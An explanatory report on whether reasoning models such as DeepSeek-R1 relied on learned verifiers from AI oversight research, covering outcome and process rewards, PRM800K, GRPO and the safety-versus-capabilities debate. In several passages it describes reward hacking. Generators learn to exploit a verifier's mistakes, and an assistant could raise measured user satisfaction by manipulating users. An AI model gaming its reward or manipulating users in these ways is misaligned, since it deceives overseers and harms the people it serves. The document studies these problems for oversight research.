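# Did reasoning models need verifiers from oversight research? The evidence from DeepSeek-R1 and outcome rewards

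## What is being asked, and what do the terms mean?

A reasoning model is a language model that works through a problem at length in writing before it answers. OpenAI released an early version of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek followed in January 2025 with DeepSeek-R1 and published an account of how it had trained the model. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* compares o1 with GPT-4o, its counterpart without reasoning training, on a set of hard science questions called GPQA Diamond. It estimates that OpenAI would have needed roughly nine times GPT-4o's training compute to get o1's improvement over GPT-4o without reasoning training.

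People who work on AI safety disagree about where the gain came from. Before 2024, several research groups had trained models to judge whether mathematical reasoning was correct, partly for safety, since people will need help supervising AI systems whose work they cannot easily check. Some critics hold that this research also helped companies build reasoning models, and so sped up the technology it was meant to control. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) fits poorly with that view, because it reports using fixed rules rather than trained judges to reward the model on mathematics, coding and logic.

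### Chain of thought, reinforcement learning and reward

A chain of thought is the text a model writes between the question and the answer, including intermediate sums, attempts and corrections. Users can often get an ordinary language model to write one by showing it worked examples or adding a phrase such as "Let's think step by step". Developers train a reasoning model to write a long one without such prompting. OpenAI hides o1's chain of thought from users, as the forum summary *OpenAI o1* notes. The written steps are not a reliable record of what the model computes. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) warn in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* that most of the reasoning may happen inside the network and never appear in the text.

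A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large body of text, which makes it fluent but gives it no particular tendency to be right. Reinforcement learning can add that tendency. The model makes an attempt, something scores it, and training adjusts the model to make attempts with a high score, or reward, more likely. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) sets out the standard vocabulary, in which an agent in some state takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, and training aims for the highest expected total reward. For a language model, the state is the question plus everything written so far, and the action is the next piece of text.

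In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and its predictions become the reward. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program sets the reward by checking the result, for example by comparing a sum with the known answer or running code against a set of tests. DeepSeek relied on RLVR for R1's reasoning.

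### A wrong step and a right answer

Suppose a model has to solve the equation (x² − 9)/(x − 3) = 8, and writes:

1. Divide the fraction term by term: x² ÷ x = x, and −9 ÷ −3 = 3. So the left side equals x + 3.
2. Then x + 3 = 8.
3. So x = 5.

The answer is right because the fraction is 16/2 = 8 when x = 5. But Step 1 is wrong, because fractions do not divide term by term. The left side equals x + 3 because x² − 9 factors into (x − 3)(x + 3), and the x − 3 cancels.

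An outcome reward depends only on the final result. In the notation of *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), slightly simplified, R_out = 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The solution above earns 1. A process reward adds up scores for the intermediate steps: R_proc = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T, where T is the number of steps. With one point for each sound step, the same solution earns 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 out of 3.

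Other schemes penalize the mistake more heavily. Uesato and colleagues asked people to find the first major mistake in a solution, then counted that step and every later one as incorrect, so this solution would get no credit. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, trained a model to estimate the probability that each step is correct and multiplied the estimates. If such a model gave the three steps 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9 (invented figures), the solution would score 0.081.

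The difference matters because training strengthens whatever earned the reward, which here includes a false rule. On the equation (x² + 9)/(x + 3) = 5, the same term-by-term division gives x = 2, but the correct solutions are 6 and −1.

Real models make errors of this sort. Uesato and colleagues give an example from a model they trained on final answers alone. It was asked how many face masks a man uses in two days if he changes his mask twice on each of three daily outings. The model correctly answered 12, but its reasoning included the statement that he "goes out 6 face masks every day". They chose the example because it was bad, and they also point out that the problem is mild in mathematics, because a false rule usually leads to wrong answers eventually, which an outcome reward then penalises. They expect outcomes to be a worse guide where bad behaviour raises the score, such as when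 a system can increase reported user satisfaction by manipulating users.

A second weakness of outcome rewards is that they don't show where a solution went wrong. A solution with nine good steps and one slip just gets 0. Lightman and colleagues call this the credit-assignment problem and think it explains much of the advantage they found for step-level feedback. But process rewards require someone to judge every step, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that a badly specified process reward is easier to hack. Reward hacking means raising the reward by exploiting its flaws, without doing the task better.

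### Verifiers

A verifier, in the broad sense, is anything that judges whether an output is correct. Some are rule-based checkers, programs that apply a fixed test by comparing an answer with a known result or running code against test cases. Others are learned verifiers, models trained to make the judgement. Developers can use either kind during training to provide the reward, or afterwards to choose the best of many candidate answers.

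Learned verifiers for reasoning come in two main types. An outcome reward model (ORM) predicts whether a whole solution reaches the right answer. To train one, researchers sample many solutions, check each final answer automatically and teach the model to predict the result. The algebra solution above would enter the training data as correct, which Lightman and colleagues call a false positive. A process reward model (PRM) scores each step, and Lightman and colleagues trained theirs on judgements by people who read the solutions line by line.

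The literature uses these terms loosely. Uesato and colleagues, for example, treat "reward model" and "verifier" as synonyms. A process reward model also does not have to learn from human judgements of steps. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes Math-Shepherd, a method that labels steps automatically by estimating how they affect the final answer. The kind of model is therefore separate from the kind of data used to train it, as *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) also stresses.

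### Why oversight researchers wanted to check steps

Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Much of the training for this depends on people judging what a model produces, which works as long as they can judge it. Scalable oversight is the attempt to supervise AI on work that people cannot easily check themselves. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two standard definitions. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues wrote of making effective use of a limited amount of human oversight, so they saw the difficulty as a shortage of human time. For Bowman and colleagues, in 2022, the difficulty was that the systems might be better than their supervisors at most of the relevant skills.

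*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) gives the example of training a language model to determine, from hundreds of pages of records, which laws a company has broken. No answer key exists, and a person would have to go through the records to grade a single verdict properly. One option is to split the task into parts that are easier to evaluate, which is how *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes scalable oversight. Checking a chain of thought step by step applies the same idea to reasoning, because someone who can't judge whether a long argument succeeds may still be able to judge whether each step follows from the one before.

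*The spectrum* (2022), an essay by Ought, a research organisation that was building tools for scientific literature review, gave two reasons to supervise process. First, some of the most important tasks, such as forecasting decades ahead or deciding policy, yield no outcome data in time to train on. Second, a system optimised for measured outcomes will eventually have an incentive to game the measurement. Uesato and colleagues explain how step-level judgement could help with the gaming. An assistant rewarded for total user satisfaction may gain by nudging users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead rate each action by itself, a later shift in their preferences does not increase the reward for the action that caused it.

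Lightman and colleagues, all at OpenAI, added that step-by-step feedback favours reasoning that people can read and directly rewards a line of thought that people have endorsed. They tested step-by-step feedback on mathematics problems, nearly all of which have answers that a program can check. The worry was about tasks without such answers, but checkable answers let them measure whether step-checking worked. They expected that answers would be harder to check in more complex domains.

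*Thoughts on process-based supervision* predicted that the method would carry a very big "alignment tax", meaning a loss of performance in exchange for safety, once AI systems became powerful enough for alignment to really matter. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) reported the reverse in mathematics, a "negative alignment tax", because the method OpenAI considered safer also solved more problems. OpenAI hoped that this would encourage others to adopt it. In a comment on *Alignment impact*, a forum copy of the announcement, one reader objected that the experiments had measured capabilities and touched on safety only by analogy.

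### The acceleration charge

That objection is close to the charge this report examines. The charge is that researchers who wanted to keep AI under human oversight developed verifiers and showed that they improve reasoning, and that companies used this work to build more capable models sooner, leaving less time to make them safe.

The charge that safety research speeds up capabilities is older than reasoning models. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended his earlier work on human feedback against the complaint that it had done more harm than good. He expected safety research to account for only a small part of progress in capabilities, and was increasingly certain that others would have developed RLHF anyway. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, from the AI safety company Conjecture, answered that what seems obvious to one researcher may not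 be obvious to the rest of the field, and that small early advances can have large effects later. *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research* raised the same suspicion about scalable oversight, saying that it looked "mostly like capabilities research". Its main objection, however, was that the safety argument is circular if people trust a system because they trusted the AI assistant that helped to check it.

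Verifier research can easily be classed as either oversight or capabilities research. *Confirmation bias* (2025) mentions the first verifiers for school mathematics in its review of work on oversight. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) includes step-level verification among the ways to improve an existing model's performance.

### Three senses of "needed"

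The question of whether reasoning models needed verifiers from oversight research combines at least three questions. "Verifiers" here means learned verifiers of the kind oversight researchers built. Nobody doubts that DeepSeek needed some way to tell right answers from wrong ones.

- Necessity: developers could not have trained such models without these verifiers.
- Use: developers did in fact use these verifiers to train them.
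- Timing: the research brought the models sooner.

One good counterexample would refute the claim of necessity, and DeepSeek-R1 is the obvious candidate. The claim of use has to be checked against the record for each company, since DeepSeek's report doesn't show how OpenAI trained o1 some months earlier. The claim about timing is the hardest of the three to establish, because it requires a comparison with a world in which nobody did the research. Attempts at such comparisons produce rough guesses. In the comments under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, for example, one participant estimated that if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT, progress towards advanced AI would have been delayed by between one and four weeks.

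Evidence for one of these claims does not settle the others, except that necessity implies use. If a company trained with a process reward model when a simple answer checker would have worked as well and as soon, use would be true but necessity and timing would be false. If no company used such a model, but managers decided from the published results that long written reasoning was worth paying for, timing would be true without use. Even necessity would not show that oversight research deserves the credit or the blame for the date, since engineers with purely commercial aims might have built the same verifiers in the same year.

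The acceleration charge is a claim about timing. DeepSeek-R1 is most directly evidence about whether reasoning models needed verifiers from oversight research, so anyone who cites it against the charge still has to explain what a result from January 2025 shows about when those models would have arrived.

### Timeline

- **2021:** Cobbe and colleagues train verifiers to pick out correct solutions to school mathematics problems.
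- **May 2023:** Lightman and colleagues publish *Let's Verify Step by Step*, with about 800,000 human labels on single steps of reasoning.
- **September 2024:** OpenAI releases o1-preview.
- **January 2025:** DeepSeek releases DeepSeek-R1 and reports that it used rule-based rewards for reasoning tasks.
- **Later in 2025 and 2026:** Learned verifiers return, among them models that write out an analysis before they give a score.

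## What did verifier research show before 2025, and why was it done?

In 2021 even the largest language models often failed at math word problems that a bright middle-school student could solve. One wrong step could spoil a solution, and the models wrote their answers piece by piece with no way to go back and correct it. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) roughly extrapolated that, with scaling alone, a model would need about 10¹⁶ parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) to solve 80% of such problems. That was more than 50,000 times as many as their largest model had, so they looked for a method that relied less on model size.

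### Picking one answer out of a hundred

Cobbe and his colleagues worked at OpenAI. They hired contractors to write about 8,500 school problems with solutions in ordinary English, a dataset called GSM8K. Each problem takes between two and eight steps of basic arithmetic. They then built a verifier in three stages:

1. They briefly trained a language model, the generator, on the worked solutions.
2. The generator wrote 100 solutions to each training problem, and a program marked every solution right or wrong by its final answer alone.
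3. They trained a second model, the verifier, to predict those marks.

For each new problem, the generator again wrote 100 solutions, and the system returned the one with the highest verifier score. This is best-of-N reranking with N = 100. The verifier is an outcome reward model because it learned only from final answers.

A 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier did slightly better than a 175-billion-parameter model without one, so Cobbe and colleagues equated the gain to a roughly thirtyfold increase in model size. The small model generated 100 solutions per problem and the large one generated only one, so the verifier reduced the model size needed but not the computation per problem. OpenAI reported in its announcement that the system scored 55% on a set of problems where a small sample of children aged 9 to 12 scored 60%.

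The verifier didn't help when there were few training problems, probably because it memorised their answers. It worked surprisingly well when it was much smaller than the generator, which made Cobbe and colleagues suspect that it often relied on coarse cues rather than thorough checking. With the 6-billion-parameter model, scores rose as the generator produced more solutions, up to about 400 per problem, and then fell. They attributed the fall to a long enough search eventually finding wrong solutions that the verifier rated highly.

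### Right answers with wrong reasoning

A year later, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind used the same problems with a 70-billion-parameter model. They measured final-answer error, the share of problems the model gets wrong, and trace error, the share of correctly answered problems in which human readers find at least one mistake in the written reasoning. They kept the two apart for safety reasons, since a program can easily reject wrong answers, but checking the answer doesn't reveal mistakes in the reasoning behind a right one.

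The researchers trained generators in several ways. Some learned from human-written solutions, which is a process-based method because the model imitates every step. Others started from only five worked examples and learned from final answers. The model wrote 96 solutions per problem, a program kept those with the right answer, and the model trained on them, for up to five rounds. In further runs, a learned verifier selected the training solutions instead of the answer key. Training a model on its own selected solutions is a simple form of reinforcement learning.

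The system drew 96 samples for each test problem. Without a verifier, it returned the most common answer by majority vote. With a verifier, it added up the scores of the samples that gave each answer and returned the answer with the highest total. The verifier was either an outcome reward model (ORM) or a process reward model (PRM). The PRM learned from 9,856 human step labels across 1,560 solutions.

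| Generator's training | Choice among samples | Final-answer error (%) | Trace error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Final answers only | ORM | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| Human-written solutions | ORM | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Human-written solutions | PRM | 14.1 | 3.5 |
| Reinforcement learning from an ORM | ORM | 13.8 | 5.5 |
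| Human-written solutions, then reinforcement learning from an ORM | ORM | 12.7 | 3.4 |
| Human-written solutions, then reinforcement learning from a PRM | PRM | 12.9 | 3.8 |

Training on final answers gave nearly the same accuracy as training on human solutions and used only one to four tokens (short pieces of text) of human input per question instead of hundreds, but the reasoning behind the answers was worse. The error rates for the reasoning traces are noisy because the readers disagreed. The 19.8% in the top row would be 7.9% if both readers had to agree on an error and 31.7% if one was enough, so the differences among the lowest trace error rates mean little.

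The ORM judged steps better than its training would suggest. Its predictions after each step matched the human step labels 85% of the time, compared with 77% for the final-answer labels it was trained on. Uesato and colleagues suspected that recognising a sound step is easier for a model than working out the answer. They warned that this might not hold outside mathematics.

Their experiments with reinforcement learning are the closest early precedent for the choice DeepSeek later faced, and the learned verifier worked better than the answer key. When the generator wrote a single answer, with no vote or reranking, its error rate was 36.4% if its training solutions were selected with the answer key and 31.5% if they were selected with an ORM. For generators first trained on human solutions, the error rates were 35.0% with the answer key, 31.2% with an ORM and 34.4% with a PRM. The ORM, which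 had itself learned from final answers, therefore helped most, and the human step labels brought no further improvement. However, these experiments involved only a few rounds of training on school arithmetic, so they are slim evidence about reinforcement learning on a much larger scale.

Uesato and colleagues concluded that outcome feedback suits tasks with a reliable and complete test of success, and that process feedback suits the rest. DeepSeek's use of rules for mathematics and code is consistent with that conclusion.

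### 800,000 labels on single steps

Lightman and colleagues moved to harder problems and collected far more human judgements. They used MATH, a dataset of high-school competition problems, and the base version of GPT-4, which had not been trained on human preferences. They gave the model some extra training on mathematical text and had it write solutions one step per line. People then labelled each step positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for cases such as a valid but unhelpful suggestion. In a talk that OpenAI posted in July 2023, Hunter Lightman said the company had recruited doctoral students in mathematics and physics for the work.

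OpenAI published the resulting dataset, PRM800K, which has about 800,000 usable labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Because labels were expensive, the team mostly showed people solutions that the current PRM rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, since the PRM had to be wrong about at least one step in each. The team retrained the PRM between rounds of labelling. A smaller simulation suggested that this selection made each label about as useful as 2.6 labels on randomly chosen solutions.

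The formula for combining the step scores made little difference to the final result, which was 78.2% using the product of the scores and 77.6% using the lowest score.

For the main test, the generator wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems kept out of training. The PRM picked one solution per problem, and a program checked its final answer. The PRM's picks were right on 78.2% of the problems. According to Lightman's talk, an ORM reached 72.4% and a majority vote 69.6%. The PRM's lead grew with the number of solutions per problem. On more than 200 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the PRM scored 72.9%, the ORM 63.8% and the majority vote 61.3%.

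One of the problems asks for a simplified form of tan 100° + 4 sin 100°, which equals −√3. GPT-4 got it right in only about one in a thousand attempts, but the PRM still gave its highest score to a correct solution. This shows how much selection can help when the model has written at least one correct solution.

Most of the improvement over the earlier record on MATH came without a learned verifier. The best earlier score was 50.3%, from Google's Minerva model, and GPT-4 reached 69.6% with a majority vote and no verifier. The ORM scored about three percentage points higher than the vote, and the PRM about six points higher than the ORM.

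### Doubts about the baseline

The six-point gap between the PRM and the ORM does not isolate the value of checking steps, because the two models learned from different solutions and the ORM's training set was about ten times as large. Grading by final answer also counted solutions as correct when they reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, which may have lowered the ORM's score.

Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a cleaner comparison with much smaller models, using the large PRM in place of human labellers. They trained verifiers on identical sets of solutions with three kinds of label:

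- step labels from the large PRM, up to the first mistake;
- one label per solution from the large PRM, which counted a solution as correct only if every step passed;
- one label per solution from the answer key.

Step labels worked best at every dataset size, followed by whole-solution labels from the large PRM and then labels from the answer key. So the ORM's disadvantage came partly from false positives and partly from labels that didn't show where a solution had gone wrong.

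The team was unsure which whole-solution method was the fair baseline. Checking final answers is the most direct form of outcome supervision, but solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning are arguably a bigger problem in MATH than elsewhere. The team preferred to use the PRM's whole-solution labels, a cautious choice because it makes the advantage of step labels look smaller, and invited readers to draw their own conclusions. For DeepSeek-R1, checking final answers is the more relevant comparison, because DeepSeek rewarded mathematics that way. Getting whole-solution labels from a large PRM also requires building the PRM first.

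Lightman and colleagues' results also seem to conflict with those of Uesato and colleagues, who had found little difference in accuracy between process and outcome feedback. Lightman and colleagues attribute this mainly to the amount of data. Uesato and colleagues had about one-eightieth as many step labels as PRM800K contains. In Lightman and colleagues' experiments, a small amount of step labelling did about as well as a large amount of outcome labelling, but step labels gave better results whenever both kinds of verifier learned from the same solutions.

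Lightman said in his talk that once false positives were removed, the rest of the gap might disappear if the ORM had much more data. Each new problem adds to the cost of human step labels, whereas a program can check millions of final answers for very little money. If he was right, the advantage of step labels in mathematics was partly efficiency, and a laboratory with enough computing power could make up for it.

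### Choosing a solution and learning to write one

Lightman and colleagues deliberately did not use their verifier to train the generator with reinforcement learning, though they called this "a natural next step." The same generator wrote all the solutions, and accuracy improved only because the system selected better ones.

They asked whether a verifier trained on steps picks correct solutions more reliably than one trained on outcomes, while DeepSeek asked whether a generator can learn to reason when fixed rules supply the reward. The answer to both questions can be yes, so DeepSeek-R1 does not test their claim.

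The two uses also place different demands on a verifier. Training problems come with known answers, so a program can reward the model without judging its reasoning. A user's new problem has no answer key, so a system that chooses among several attempts has to take a vote or use some other judge. A verifier is also easier to fool during training, because the generator changes in response to the scores and can learn to write solutions that exploit the verifier's mistakes. In Cobbe and colleagues' experiments, a long enough search found such solutions even though the generator never changed. A PRM that picks well from a fixed set of solutions might still make a poor reward, and the 2023 results don't settle whether it would.

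OpenAI's announcement blurred this distinction by saying it had trained a model to reach a new record "by rewarding each correct step of reasoning", which sounds as if the model that solved the problems had received the rewards. In a talk that OpenAI posted some weeks later, Lightman said his team had used the labels only to train models that rate solutions, and that how to train a model to write better solutions was still an open question. He thought it odd that GPT-4 could learn to identify wrong steps but still write them.

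### Were these safety projects?

The 2021 work aimed to improve performance. Cobbe and colleagues wanted a method that scaled better than simply enlarging the model. OpenAI described recognising incorrect arguments as a key challenge "in developing more general AI". The closest thing to an oversight argument was the remark that people can read solutions in ordinary English more easily than bare equations. Cobbe and colleagues also mention another group that was then training a model to rank solutions to mathematics problems, so more than one laboratory was pursuing the idea.

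Checking steps has a different history. Ought argued for supervising process in a 2022 essay, but said almost nothing in the argument was new and gave most of the credit for any new ideas to Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, and Jonathan Uesato. *Thoughts on process-based supervision* adds that the writer Holden Karnofsky, who also promoted the approach, got it mainly from Christiano. Uesato and his co-author Ramana Kumar had already written about how to stop AI systems from tampering with their own feedback. Later in 2022, they and their colleagues tested process feedback on school problems, in what they believed was the first empirical paper to discuss the distinction between process and outcome in those terms.

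Even this work had appeal beyond safety. Ought counted only the protection against gaming as "better alignment" and described the gains on long-term tasks as "better differential capabilities". Uesato and colleagues reported record accuracy as well as fewer reasoning errors, and acknowledged that school mathematics was too narrow for studying some safety problems.

The 2023 study drew on both lines of work. Three of its ten authors, Karl Cobbe, Vineet Kosaraju and John Schulman, had worked on the 2021 verifiers, and its ORM used the same method. Its comparison of process and outcome feedback followed the DeepMind paper. In a section headed "Alignment impact", Lightman and colleagues described process supervision as inherently safer. They welcomed the negative alignment tax because companies under pressure to release the most capable model may skip a safety method that reduces performance.

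In a talk posted by OpenAI, Lightman described his team, MathGen, mainly as working on how to make language models better at hard reasoning problems. He said one of its core questions was whether such models could ever solve problems that nobody had solved. Near the end, he mentioned alignment as an implication of the project that was exciting to think about.

The forum reader who objected that the experiments had measured capabilities was right about what they measured. Lightman and colleagues judged the selected solutions by their final answers and, unlike Uesato and colleagues, did not report how many contained bad reasoning. The main safety argument was that process supervision rewards a model for reasoning in ways that people endorse, but the model that did the reasoning in this study received no such reward. Calling the result a negative alignment tax therefore relied on arguments that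 the method was safer, which the experiments did not test.

The safety motive could still be sincere, because it fits some of the design choices. For example, labellers stopped at the first mistake, partly to limit their work. Without an answer key, a person has to find a mistake to know that a solution is wrong, so marking its position takes little extra effort. MATH has answer keys, so this reason matters mainly for the harder domains where the researchers expected to have none. They also defended their preferred baseline by what it would represent outside MATH.

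Earlier results also make OpenAI's spending on step labels hard to explain. In 2022 DeepMind had found that cheap final-answer labels gave almost the same accuracy as more expensive supervision. OpenAI still collected more than a million step labels, including some it later discarded as unusable. Its researchers may have cared about the reasoning itself, or they may have bet that step labels would raise accuracy on harder problems. Readers can't tell which from published papers, because a company can easily add a safety rationale to work it wants to do anyway.

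The motives may be inseparable even in principle. A mathematician at the talk asked about proofs, which have no final answer to look up. Lightman replied that checking steps suited proofs for that reason, but that people able to supervise harder mathematics were scarce and expensive. A company that wants a better theorem-proving system and a safety researcher who wants to supervise a system more skilled than its supervisors both face this shortage, so both have reason to build a verifier that can check steps.

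The motive in 2023 is therefore best described as mixed. The team's stated goal was better mathematics, but it also took the benefit to alignment seriously in some design choices. Critics can attribute step-level feedback and PRM800K to oversight research, but not outcome reward models, which OpenAI had already built in 2021 to raise scores by choosing among a hundred answers.

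## How was DeepSeek-R1 trained to reason?

DeepSeek trained two reasoning models. It made the first, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, meaning a language model that has only learned to predict text. R1-Zero solved hard problems, but its output was awkward to read, so DeepSeek trained a second model, DeepSeek-R1, for general use, with the help of some of that output. The company released both in January 2025 with a first report. A peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), followed in *Nature* with a long supplement on the training. DeepSeek later expanded its original report, and a few figures differ between versions.

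### One round of training

R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for any one token. Developers usually begin by having a base model imitate worked examples, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. DeepSeek skipped it for R1-Zero, partly because imitating people might have kept the model from finding other ways to solve problems. Each round of training then went as follows:

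1. DeepSeek put a question into a fixed template. The template describes an assistant that first reasons and then answers, and asks for each part between its own pair of markers.
2. The model wrote 16 separate outputs for the question.
3. A program scored each output.
4. The training algorithm compared the 16 scores and adjusted the model.

The template doesn't tell the model to reflect or to try a particular strategy, because DeepSeek wanted to see what the training would produce without such advice. Nathan Lambert notes in Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* (2025) that base models tend to ramble and never stop, and that asking for a marked answer, as the template does, avoids this. He suspects this would fail with older base models that had seen no examples of instructions and responses.

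The score combined an accuracy reward and a format reward. In mathematics, the model had to put its final answer in a set place, such as a box, where a program could compare it with the known result. For code, a compiler ran the solution against test cases. The accuracy reward was 1 for a correct solution and 0 otherwise, according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models doesn’t provide all the answers*. The format reward depended on whether the model put its reasoning between the designated markers. Lambert thinks the accuracy reward accounted for most of the learning and the format reward mainly kept the output stable.

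Neither reward depended on whether the reasoning was sound, so the earlier algebra solution with the false rule about fractions would have earned the full reward.

### How GRPO turns scores into training

The algorithm is called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), where "policy" means the model in training. DeepSeek had introduced it in an earlier paper on mathematics. A common alternative, PPO, trains a second network, the critic, to estimate how much reward to expect. The critic is usually as large as the model. GRPO has no critic and uses the group's average score as its estimate.

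*DeepSeek-R1* defines the advantage of output i in a group of G outputs as

A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G),

where r_i is the reward for that output and std is the standard deviation. Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and outputs with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose 4 of the 16 outputs are right and all 16 follow the format. The format reward adds the same amount to every score, so it cancels out. That leaves four rewards of 1 and twelve of 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each right output gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73 and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58.

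The same formula gives these values for other groups:

| Right outputs out of 16 | Advantage of each right output | Advantage of each wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to reward | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | none to penalise |

Training therefore pushes the model strongly toward a rare success and strongly away from a rare failure. If all the outputs are right or all are wrong, every accuracy reward equals the average, and the model learns nothing about correctness from that group. It could still learn about format if some outputs broke the format rules.

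GRPO also limits how far the model moves. It maximises the average over the group of

min(ρ_i A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i) − β D_KL.

Here ρ_i is the probability that the updated model writes output i, divided by the probability under the version that wrote it. If ε were 0.2, a correct output would stop contributing to the objective once the model had become 20% more likely to write it. D_KL measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy, and β sets the penalty for drifting.

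The advantage applies to the whole output, so when a solution receives +1.73, training strengthens its mistakes and detours along with its good steps. Lightman and colleagues hoped to solve this credit-assignment problem with step labels. DeepSeek accepted the problem and relied on training over many questions, where habits that lead to right answers should appear more often in the rewarded outputs than other habits.

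The method also relies heavily on the base model, because the answer checker can only reward a solution that the model has already written. Suppose a model solves a question once in a thousand attempts, as GPT-4 did with the trigonometry problem in the 2023 study. A group of 16 attempts would contain a right answer only about 1.6% of the time, and the other groups would teach the model nothing about how to solve that question. If the model solved the question 15.6% of the time, about 93% of groups would contain a right answer.

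### Questions that a program can mark

DeepSeek used about 26,000 prompts in mathematics, 17,000 in code, 22,000 in science and 15,000 in logic. It left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine.

Step-level verifiers would have helped most with proofs, so DeepSeek's results provide little evidence about the harder tasks that oversight researchers had in mind.

The first report did not describe this data. Lambert called the omission "absolutely crucial" in Interconnects because he thought the questions and the reward mattered more than the fine details of the algorithm. He also couldn't tell how DeepSeek had scaled the different rewards before adding them.

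### What changed during training

DeepSeek tracked progress on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the average score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The January 2025 version gave a final score of 71.0%, and Lambert remarked at the time that the curve still seemed to be rising. Accuracy on the hardest MATH problems rose from about 55% to 90%, while accuracy on the easier ones reached 90% or more early on.

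The outputs also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. DeepSeek did not reward length, but longer attempts left room to check a result or start again, and these attempts apparently succeeded more often. Words associated with reflection, such as "mistake", "verify" and "check", became five to seven times as frequent. The word "wait" hardly appeared early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000.

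In one output, an intermediate version of the model stops partway through an equation, writes that it is having an "aha moment", and goes back over its steps. DeepSeek presented this as a sign that the right incentives can produce advanced problem-solving without explicit teaching. It matters for the debate about verifiers because checking one's own work resembles what a separate verifier would do. But word counts measure only what the model wrote. Subbarao Kambhampati, who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, told Science News that conclusions about how the models work inside were premature.

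The score gains are easier to trust, although a model can do well on a published test because its training data included the questions. DeepSeek took its mathematics prompts for reinforcement learning from competitions held before 2023 and removed text that overlapped with the test questions, but it admits that this filter misses paraphrases. The 2025 AIME is a better check because it took place after R1's release. R1 solved 75% of its problems and o1 solved 80%.

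Training R1-Zero took about 198 hours on 512 Nvidia H800 chips. DeepSeek values this at $202,000, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip per hour. Preparing data for the later stages cost another $10,000 and training R1 cost $82,000, for a total of $294,000. The total excludes the base model and the early experiments, which DeepSeek ran on different chips. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) puts the cost of the base model at roughly $6 million, so reasoning training added about 5%.

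R1-Zero's training still involved a lot of reinforcement learning by the standards of the time. It took thousands of updates, whereas Lambert's team had normally used hundreds for its open model Tülu 3, and only about 50 for its largest models. The 2022 DeepMind experiments, in which an outcome reward model worked better than the answer key, were far smaller still. R1-Zero shows that an answer key can be enough, but DeepSeek didn't publish a similar comparison at its own scale, so the results don't show whether it was the best choice.

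### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero often mixed languages within a single chain of thought, and its answers could be hard to follow. DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and trained R1 in four stages:

1. **Examples to start from.** The model imitated a few thousand long, readable chains of thought. Some came from R1-Zero's output, and people edited some of them.
2. **Reinforcement learning for reasoning.** DeepSeek repeated the R1-Zero procedure with an added reward for the share of words in the intended language.
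3. **A larger set of examples.** The model from the second stage wrote several solutions to each of many problems, and DeepSeek kept correct, readable ones. This gave about 600,000 reasoning samples, some of which another language model had checked against known answers. DeepSeek added about 200,000 samples on writing, factual questions and other tasks, then trained V3-Base again on the whole set.
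4. **Reinforcement learning for general use.** Rules still set the reward for mathematics, code and logic, while learned reward models scored helpfulness and harmlessness.

In a test with a smaller model, the language reward slightly reduced performance on code, but DeepSeek kept it because people prefer reasoning they can read. Lightman and colleagues had claimed readable reasoning as a benefit of step-by-step feedback. DeepSeek got some of that benefit from a reward calculated by counting words.

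The table compares R1-Zero and R1 with DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary chat model, which is built on the same base model. The figures come from the expanded report. Scores are percentages, except for Codeforces, a programming competition site, where the score is a contestant rating.

| Test | V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 39.2 | 77.9 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (mathematics) | 43.2 | 88.1 | 78.8 |
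| GPQA Diamond (science) | 59.1 | 75.8 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 36.2 | 50.0 | 65.9 |
| Codeforces (programming) | 1134 | 1444 | 2029 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 86.1 | 46.6 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 70.0 | 24.7 | 87.6 |

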